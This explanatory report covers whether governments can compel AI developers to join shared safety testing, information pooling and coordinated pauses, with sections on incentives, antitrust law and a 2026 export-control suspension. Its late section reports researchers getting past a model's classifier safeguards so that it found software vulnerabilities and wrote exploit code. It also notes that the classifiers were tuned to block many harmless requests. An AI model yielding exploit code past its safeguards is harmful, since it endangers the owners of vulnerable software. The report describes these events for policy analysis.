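# Can governments compel AI developers to join shared safety testing, information pooling and deployment pauses?

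## What would developers be made to join, and why would one refuse?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). Each still decides largely for itself how to test a new model, whom to tell about the results and when to release it. Some safety measures achieve little if only one company takes them. If four developers hold back models that could help someone build a biological weapon but a fifth releases one, a would-be weapon-maker can use the fifth developer's model.

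In the autumn of 2026 several chief executives began to say this themselves. On 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay proposing principles for legislation. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

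Most of what a law might make developers join comes down to testing, information or delay.

Shared safety testing means that several developers' models are tested by a common body, by a common method or by one another's developers, and that the results are available beyond the firm tested. For example, a government laboratory could receive every new frontier model a month before release, set each one the same two hundred hacking tasks and send all the scores to a regulator. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could do this. Hiring a reviewer to check one company's own reports does not count, because nobody learns how a rival's model would have done.

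Under information pooling, each developer passes incident reports, test results or threat data to a common store or to the other developers. The pool might include findings like the one Anthropic announced on 30 November, that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Ya Libnan noted that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Anthropic disclosed the finding voluntarily, whereas a compulsory pool would require developers to share such findings even if they preferred to keep them secret.

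A coordinated pause halts the release or training of certain models at several developers at once. It might, for example, bar every company from training runs above a set size from 1 March to 1 June. Companies have also delayed models on their own, which leaves their competitors free to continue. Anthropic moved its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

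### Voluntary, conditional and compelled participation

Participation is voluntary when a developer can leave without legal consequence, as with the White House accord that Meta and five other technology companies signed in September 2026. The signers "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses the date may lose some reputation, but probably not much else.

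A conditional mandate is a duty that a firm accepts in exchange for a licence, a contract or access to a market. For example, a defence ministry might buy models only from developers that submit to a joint test. A developer can refuse and go without the sale. The pressure to accept depends on what the firm would lose by refusing. A company with no government customers can ignore the ministry. But if nobody may sell a model without a licence, developers have so little choice that a condition on the licence works much like an order.

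Under a direct order, the government requires a class of developers to take part and enforces the requirement with fines or court injunctions. Amodei's November proposals take this approach. As InfoCom describes them, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and the government could block the training or deployment of a model if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

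### Free-riders and holdouts

A joint scheme can fail because of a free-rider, a party that stays out and still enjoys the benefits. It can also fail because of a holdout, a party that withholds consent the scheme needs, often to obtain better terms. The standard example of a holdout is a mineral owner who will not sign a drilling agreement. The two problems need different remedies. A government can deal with free-riders by putting parties that stay out at a disadvantage. To deal with a holdout, it needs a rule that lets the others go ahead without the holdout's consent, on terms that somebody else sets.

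An example with invented numbers illustrates the free-rider's position. Three developers each decide whether to pause. Whether or not it pauses, each gets a safety benefit of 10 if all three pause, 6 if two do, 3 if one does and 0 if none does. Pausing reduces a developer's payoff by 4. If only some pause, they also lose business worth 3 in total to those that carry on, with the loss and the gain each split evenly within the group. The table gives the result for any one developer.

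| What the other two do | It pauses | It refuses | It refuses and pays a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 |
| One pauses | 6 − 4 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Neither pauses | 3 − 4 − 3 = −4 | 0 | −5 |

If all three developers pause, each ends up with 6. If none does, each ends up with 0, so all of them would prefer the pause. Yet refusing leaves a developer better off in every row, by 3 in the top row and by 4 in the other two. Self-interest is therefore enough to make the pause collapse, even if no developer is reckless.

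A penalty above 4 reverses the result in every row. A penalty between 3 and 4 makes pausing worthwhile only for a developer that expects both of the others to pause, so the result depends on whether the developers trust one another to do so. A conditional mandate can have the same effect as a fine. If a contract worth 5 goes only to developers that pause, a firm that wants the contract loses as much by not pausing as it would from a penalty of 5.

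If the pause instead takes effect only when all three developers sign, none of them can free-ride, because a refusal brings everyone back to 0. But the last developer to sign then has a veto, and it can demand a good part of the 12 that the other two would gain between them. This is the holdout problem, and the cleanest way to solve it is to remove the veto.

The example assumes, above all, that the safety benefit is real. If the benefit is zero, a law that forces the pause leaves each developer 4 worse off. The example also assumes that refusal can be detected. If the authorities catch only half of the developers who secretly keep training, a fine must exceed 8 to have the same effect as a certain fine above 4. It further assumes that the three developers are identical, that they choose only once, and that no fourth developer is beyond the law's reach. The table also omits effects on the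 public and on customers. The public shares the risk, so a government might reasonably want a pause that leaves the developers worse off, while customers lose out by waiting for a useful model.

### The reasons developers give

The reason for refusing that best matches the table is fear of losing ground to rivals, and Anthropic has stated it publicly. In September 2023 the company published the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy said Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others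 moved ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The bottom row of the table shows this case, with the lone pauser at −4.

Anthropic did retain some promises that depend on what other developers do. It will delay development where it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors once it has strong evidence that all of those with comparable models can make such an argument. If we take these promises at face value, Anthropic would pause in the top row and pass up the extra 3. If the other developers felt the same, a law would mostly need to provide proof that everyone had paused, and a fairly small penalty would be enough. However, Anthropic concedes that it will often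 not know enough to tell whether these conditions hold.

The old pledge may never have been binding. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. They conclude that an honest retreat is better than a promise the company would not have kept. But they also see a loss, because an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

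In April 2026, however, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause when it saw fit, and in November it postponed its next big training run, though no rule required it to. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime and will make up part of the lost time. So a developer can accept some delay alone, but there seems to be a limit. According to InfoCom, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a powerful new model to help build its successor, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The shorter wait is only a trial, but the gap is consistent with the table.

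An American law that binds every American developer removes the fear of losing ground to American rivals, but not to Chinese ones. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and Amodei shares part of that worry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him calling it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. He proposes blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies are far enough ahead to be cautious without being overtaken.

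To cover this objection, the example needs a fourth developer that is beyond the law's reach and takes all 3 units of business when the other three pause. Each of the three now loses a further 1, so the pause leaves them better off only if the safety benefit stays above 5 while the fourth keeps working. That depends on how far behind the fourth is, which nobody can settle in the abstract. The objection is much stronger against a long pause than against shared testing or pooled incident reports, which don't require anyone to stop training.

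Developers may also refuse in order to protect trade secrets. Anthropic invites outside review but forbids its reviewers to disclose confidential intellectual property or details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. It also reserves the right to withhold material from them where sharing would endanger its legal claim to confidentiality, though it expects this to be uncommon. Rivals who tested one another's models would be well placed to learn such details, and a shared record of every company's unrepaired weaknesses would be an attractive target for theft. These risks are good reasons to want strict rules on who sees what, but weaker reasons to stay out altogether, because a useful incident report can leave out most of the secrets.

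A developer may also doubt that any outside body can judge its models properly, and the state of the science gives it some support. In its account of the February change, Anthropic (2026) admitted that model evaluation often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time the trials finished. A regulator with the power to block a release would have to rely on the same tests and trials.

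Some critics distrust the people who would write the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" and argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. He has a point about fixed costs, because in the example a firm for which pausing costs 11 instead of 4 loses even when everyone pauses. A law could exempt small developers, and Anthropic itself recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens, but an exemption helps only if small models are not dangerous, which safety advocates dispute.

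Zuckerberg doubts that there is a collective problem to solve at all. In a post on 15 September 2026, he wrote that every lab has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safety requires. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him on Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent for several months: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". He argued that users will abandon agents that do not follow their instructions and that companies face liability for harm. Later that month he told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination", according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He resists a joint pause more than outside testing. He called independent evaluators industry best practice and asked for a larger and more varied group of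 them, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026).

If he is right, the table is wrong because most of the safety benefit goes to the developer that takes the precautions, and refusing is no longer the better choice. This is quite plausible for an agent that leaks its user's data, since the customer notices and leaves. It is much less plausible for harm to people who were never customers, or for damage larger than any company could pay for. Reuters reported that in August 2026 Meta itself agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about harms to children and teenagers. Liability on that scale is a serious deterrent, which supports his view. But it comes after the alleged harm, so it can't replace a pause that has to happen beforehand.

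Meta and Anthropic both have money at stake. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Portfolio's *Kimondta a techóriás vezére* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before Amodei asked Congress for rules, according to UA.News. But these financial interests don't show how large the risk is. A developer that honestly puts the benefit of a universal pause at 3 instead of 10 expects to lose 1 even if every rival complies. A penalty would make that developer pause without showing that its estimate was wrong.

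## How far can developers get by agreement?

Developers have agreed to a fair amount of testing and information sharing without being legally required to. By December 2026, five of them had testing agreements with the US government, and six technology companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. They have made much less progress on pauses, partly because American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down.

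### Testing by governments

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, negotiates a separate agreement with each developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) followed in May 2026. The developers let government staff examine new models, often before release, and the staff report back to each model's developer. The centre can run the same test on models from all five companies, but rivals and the public see only what the centre or the developer chooses to publish. Meta is not one of the five, and no law requires developers to sign.

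President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, whom the developer and officials choose together. Rules on confidentiality and intellectual property limit what the government may do with the model. Officials can share their assessments with developers where they think it appropriate, but no developer has a right to see a rival's result.

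The 30 days are the maximum period for the government's access, and no developer has to wait that long. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House dropped plans to sign that version in May, after Trump worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

The order has no consequences for a developer that refuses to take part. Under one clause, the testing section can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but another part of the order preserves any powers agencies already hold under other laws. The tests are also narrow enough that a model that was bad at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses could fall outside them altogether.

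The same order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can pool what they learn about software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse checks reported flaws and coordinates patch distribution. Participation is again voluntary, and the clearinghouse covers flaws in software generally, so a developer whose model had deceived its testers would have no particular reason to report the deception there.

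Voluntary testing also depends on government support. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and misuse. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, then reversed course, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. If the Telegraph is right, developers willing to cooperate with Britain for a time risked annoying their own government.

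### Sharing between developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists those members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members share or whether any of them has withheld something important. xAI was not on the list, so it had no obligation under the agreement to share information. As a free-rider, it could still benefit if a shared warning helped the members prevent an attack.

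OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. This comes closer to shared safety testing than anything else developers have arranged among themselves, since a rival has little reason to be lenient. But as Felstead points out, the models were already public, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. It was also a pilot between two willing companies, which any other developer could ignore without penalty.

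### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of the board receives all the reports.

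So the results stay inside each company. An auditor could find a serious flaw in one company's controls without the other five hearing about it, and nobody has to run the same test on two companies' models. The signers did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and those meetings could lead to something more collective. But the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg made a similar argument against a coordinated slowdown, and he called the accord a significant positive step.

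The accord at first had no deadlines, but officials and the six companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting, which Semafor first reported. According to CNA, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies are also to produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year. The companies and the government will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum.

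These deadlines are easy to meet. A company can meet the December one by hiring an auditor, because there is no date for finishing an audit. No one has defined the "critical areas" that the companies must monitor, either. Trump described the accord as morally binding. The law firm Crowell & Moring treats it as a form of corporate self-policing in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signers accepted that turning the steps into law might later make sense, but they did not commit to supporting such a law.

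The administration has sometimes used stronger language. On 9 October, its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported. But a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing it. Unless a statute, a valid regulation or a contract required reporting, a developer that kept quiet would mainly risk the administration's displeasure.

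### A design for a joint pause

None of these arrangements requires anyone to stop training or releasing models. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*, which Felstead summarises, describes how a joint pause might work in five steps: testing, an individual pause, a coordinated pause, an investigation and a restart.

Suppose developer A tests a new model and discovers that it can break into hospital networks unaided. A stops training and fine-tuning that model, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. Once notified of the discovery, developers B and C also stop work on their own similar models and hold back related research. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place. The developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

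The third step is the difficult one, because B and C have to stop over a fault in another developer's model. Someone must also decide which models are similar enough for the pause to apply. If B decides for itself, it has an obvious reason to conclude that its own model is different. A also has a reason to test leniently, since a failed test halts its own work before anyone else's.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes the developers stop.

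| Version | What a developer promises | What holds it to the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing | Public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | To have a third party test its models, tell the other signers of a failure and pause certain work | A contract with its rivals |
| Mutual auditor | To pause when the auditor reports a failure, in its own model or another developer's | A separate contract with the auditor |
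| Pausing requirement | Nothing, since the duty comes from the state | A law or regulation |

If pausing is voluntary, each developer is still better off refusing, as in the previous section's example. A contract could change that without a new law or regulator, because the signers could agree on damages large enough to make cheating unprofitable. However, such a contract is also the form of agreement most likely to be illegal in the United States.

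### How antitrust law would treat each version

Antitrust law is meant to keep companies competing, on the theory that competition gives customers lower prices, better products and more choice. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would prohibit many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court has long held that it covers only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to show that the companies made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade.

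An agreement need not be written down, but the parties must reach some common understanding. Two petrol station owners who each raise their price after seeing the other's sign have not made an agreement, but they have if they settle the new price by telephone.

Courts use two main tests to judge whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement without asking whether the one before them did harm or had a good purpose. Price fixing and the division of markets fall into this group. So do output restrictions, in which competitors agree to produce less, as when three cement makers each promise to close a kiln for the winter. Under the rule of reason, courts look at the facts and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead notes that American courts decide most antitrust cases this way.

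If an agreement between developers breaks antitrust law, the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring civil cases. Customers can also sue, and if they win they can usually collect three times their losses.

#### Pausing alone

A developer that decides for itself to pause is fairly safe legally, because it has made no agreement, even if it knows that its rivals are pausing or hopes that they will follow its example. The legal danger starts when it seeks assurance from them, and the more the developers can rely on one another, the more their pause looks like an agreement. But a cautious developer needs that assurance to avoid being the only one to pause.

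#### A contract between rivals

Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat an agreement to pause as an output restriction and condemn it under the per se rule. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court classes as a bare restriction on output.

Developers could argue that the per se rule should not apply to them. Courts sometimes decline to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of arrangement, or in an industry where competitors must cooperate for the product to exist. The Supreme Court declined to apply it to college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the second reason, since teams cannot play a game unless they agree on the rules. The comparison is weak for AI, because a developer can build and sell a model without help from its rivals. The argument that safety pauses are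 unfamiliar is better, because no court has much experience with them.

The developers could also call the pause an ancillary restraint, a limit that a larger and legitimate joint project reasonably needs. A two-week halt while several companies investigate one newly found capability would fit that description much better than a general promise to go slower. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reports that antitrust lawyers disagree about how far this defence extends. Some see a risk that plaintiffs would allege an agreement to fix quality, and Loupia notes that the EU fined carmakers over an agreement on emissions technology. Those carmakers had held back a cleaner technology, whereas AI developers would be holding back a riskier one, but a customer who pays for the most capable model available may still see little difference.

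A pause judged under the rule of reason could still be unlawful, because courts applying that test weigh effects on competition and do not generally consider public safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad. AI developers would have to explain how a pause gave customers a better or more trustworthy product, and could not rely on the claim that racing is dangerous.

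#### A common auditor

With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, not with its rivals. Yet each still promises to stop when another developer's model fails, and Felstead thinks this promise may work like a coordinated limit on output. Courts can find an agreement between competitors who deal only through a middleman if each knows the others are making the same promise. But if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion, the developers have a plausible argument for the rule of reason, because they cannot easily use the scheme to hold back a particular competitor.

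#### A legal requirement

If a law or regulation orders the pause, developers that stop work to comply would not violate antitrust law, as Felstead briefly notes. They would not be agreeing with each other to stop, because each would have to comply even if the others did not, and the government rather than the companies would have decided how much competition to give up. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since *Noerr* (1961), even when the companies hope that the law will hurt their competitors.

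An official's encouragement does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s several large oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and they later argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved of them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining it and the companies had not used it. So if a White House adviser urged three developers to stop for a month, that would not protect any deal they then made with one another. Trump's signature on the September accord does not exempt the signers either.

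### What happened to the calls to slow down

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, ran into this law almost at once. Holland & Knight sets out the three steps he proposed. First, companies would give independent evaluators continuous, employee-like access to their systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that reached a certain skill at hacking would have to pass set alignment checks before development continued. Other limits might cover the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, the coordination would extend to non-democratic governments, with inspections to verify it.

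Anthropic made its commitment to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and it needed no antitrust permission to do so. Antitrust law becomes a problem when companies coordinate. Amodei acknowledged this and wrote that the government did not need to take part in the discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

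Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the chief executives' public endorsements on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress will make their subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

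Their case looks difficult on the public record. A chief executive who says the industry should slow down has not promised a rival that his company will do so, and *Noerr* generally protects appeals for government action. Private messages between the companies could change that assessment. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage further conversations.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the big companies might be trying to keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust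 division, suggested that existing law already allows enough collaboration, and he offered to meet with any lab that had a concrete concern. Two Biden administration officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

The officials are probably right about most safety work. Felstead expects that testing one another's models and sharing incident reports would survive an antitrust challenge, and Evan Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. The officials' confidence is less helpful on pauses, because they mostly spoke of cooperation on safety and security, which can mean sharing details of an attack without changing anyone's release date.

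By early December the developers had announced no joint pause, and Amodei had turned to legislation.

### What protection can developers get?

Clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies would help developers but would not give them everything they want. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had had since 2000. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that the work was still going on in July. On 17 November, the Chamber was still asking its contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a safety slowdown needs special protection.

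Restoring the old guidelines would do little for a pause. They offered "safety zones" to collaborators with no more than 20 percent of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent rivals. A pause that includes every leading developer would fail both tests. In 2014 the agencies also published a statement reassuring companies about sharing technical details of cyber threats. It is a good model for pooling AI incident reports, but Mondaq cautions that it does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

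A developer can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even after the most favourable reply, it could decide to sue later. Neither a letter nor a guideline stops private plaintiffs from suing, and private plaintiffs brought the September lawsuit.

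Statutes give firmer protection, though mainly for testing and information. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. Notifying the agencies can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. Felstead thinks joint work on tests would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or distribute their products, so a pause probably would not qualify. He suggests amending the act to allow pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

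The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate exemption, modelled on a 2015 law about sharing cyber threat information. The exemption would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce a risk from frontier models. A warning from one developer to another would clearly qualify, but it is much less clear whether a promise to stop training would count as assistance.

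Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for organising industry for national defence, is the closest thing in existing law to antitrust protection for a joint pause. It lets the president consult companies and arrange for them to make voluntary agreements. Companies that take part have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do to develop or carry out such an agreement. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used section 708 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

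To use it for AI, the president would have to connect the pause to national defence. That seems feasible for models that can attack power grids or help build biological weapons, and harder for a general worry about the speed of progress. The developers would then have a procedure that Congress has approved, which the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* lacked. They could promise one another to pause, which they cannot safely do now, and the legal defence would also apply if a customer sued.

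Felstead mentions section 708 only as a subject for future work. Agreements under it are voluntary, so a developer that shared Zuckerberg's doubts could decline to sign and take the customers that the others turned away.

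## What can the US executive order without a new law?

No federal statute gives the president or an agency a general power to test AI models, collect developers' safety findings or halt a release. Officials who want to do any of these must rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. So far they have tried export controls, the Defense Production Act and government purchasing rules. Export controls have had the most dramatic effect, taking two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 for almost three weeks.

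### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

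Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

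Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied to foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. He gave no reason for the restriction and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

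The letter did not require a general shutdown, and Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The letter imposed no duties on other developers.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort.

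Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

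If those results are right, blocking Fable 5 kept almost nothing from an attacker. But the results are Anthropic's own, and the company had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description, but it also comes from Anthropic. Officials may have had another motive for the block. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

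Hoefer also points out that the comparison with weaker models matters only if the government's reason for restricting a model is that it adds to what an adversary can already do. A government might instead restrict any model with a dangerous capability, on the grounds that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Anthropic's tests are a good response to the first rationale but nearly irrelevant to the second. Lutnick did not say which he was using, so other developers could not tell whether their own models were at risk of restriction.

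The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could again supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, named in an attached list, without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models after his department assessed the "diversion risks now presented", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

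By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more ordinary coding. It had also made four commitments:

- to give government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, with Anthropic staff helping the evaluators;
- to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share threat reports before publishing them and join the clearinghouse created under the June executive order;
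- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

No official had the power to demand the first two, testing and information sharing, outright. Lutnick wrote in the 26 June letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. So Anthropic made these promises under some pressure, but it is less clear how much the pressure achieved, since the company had already been doing pre-release testing with the government for nearly two years.

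### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

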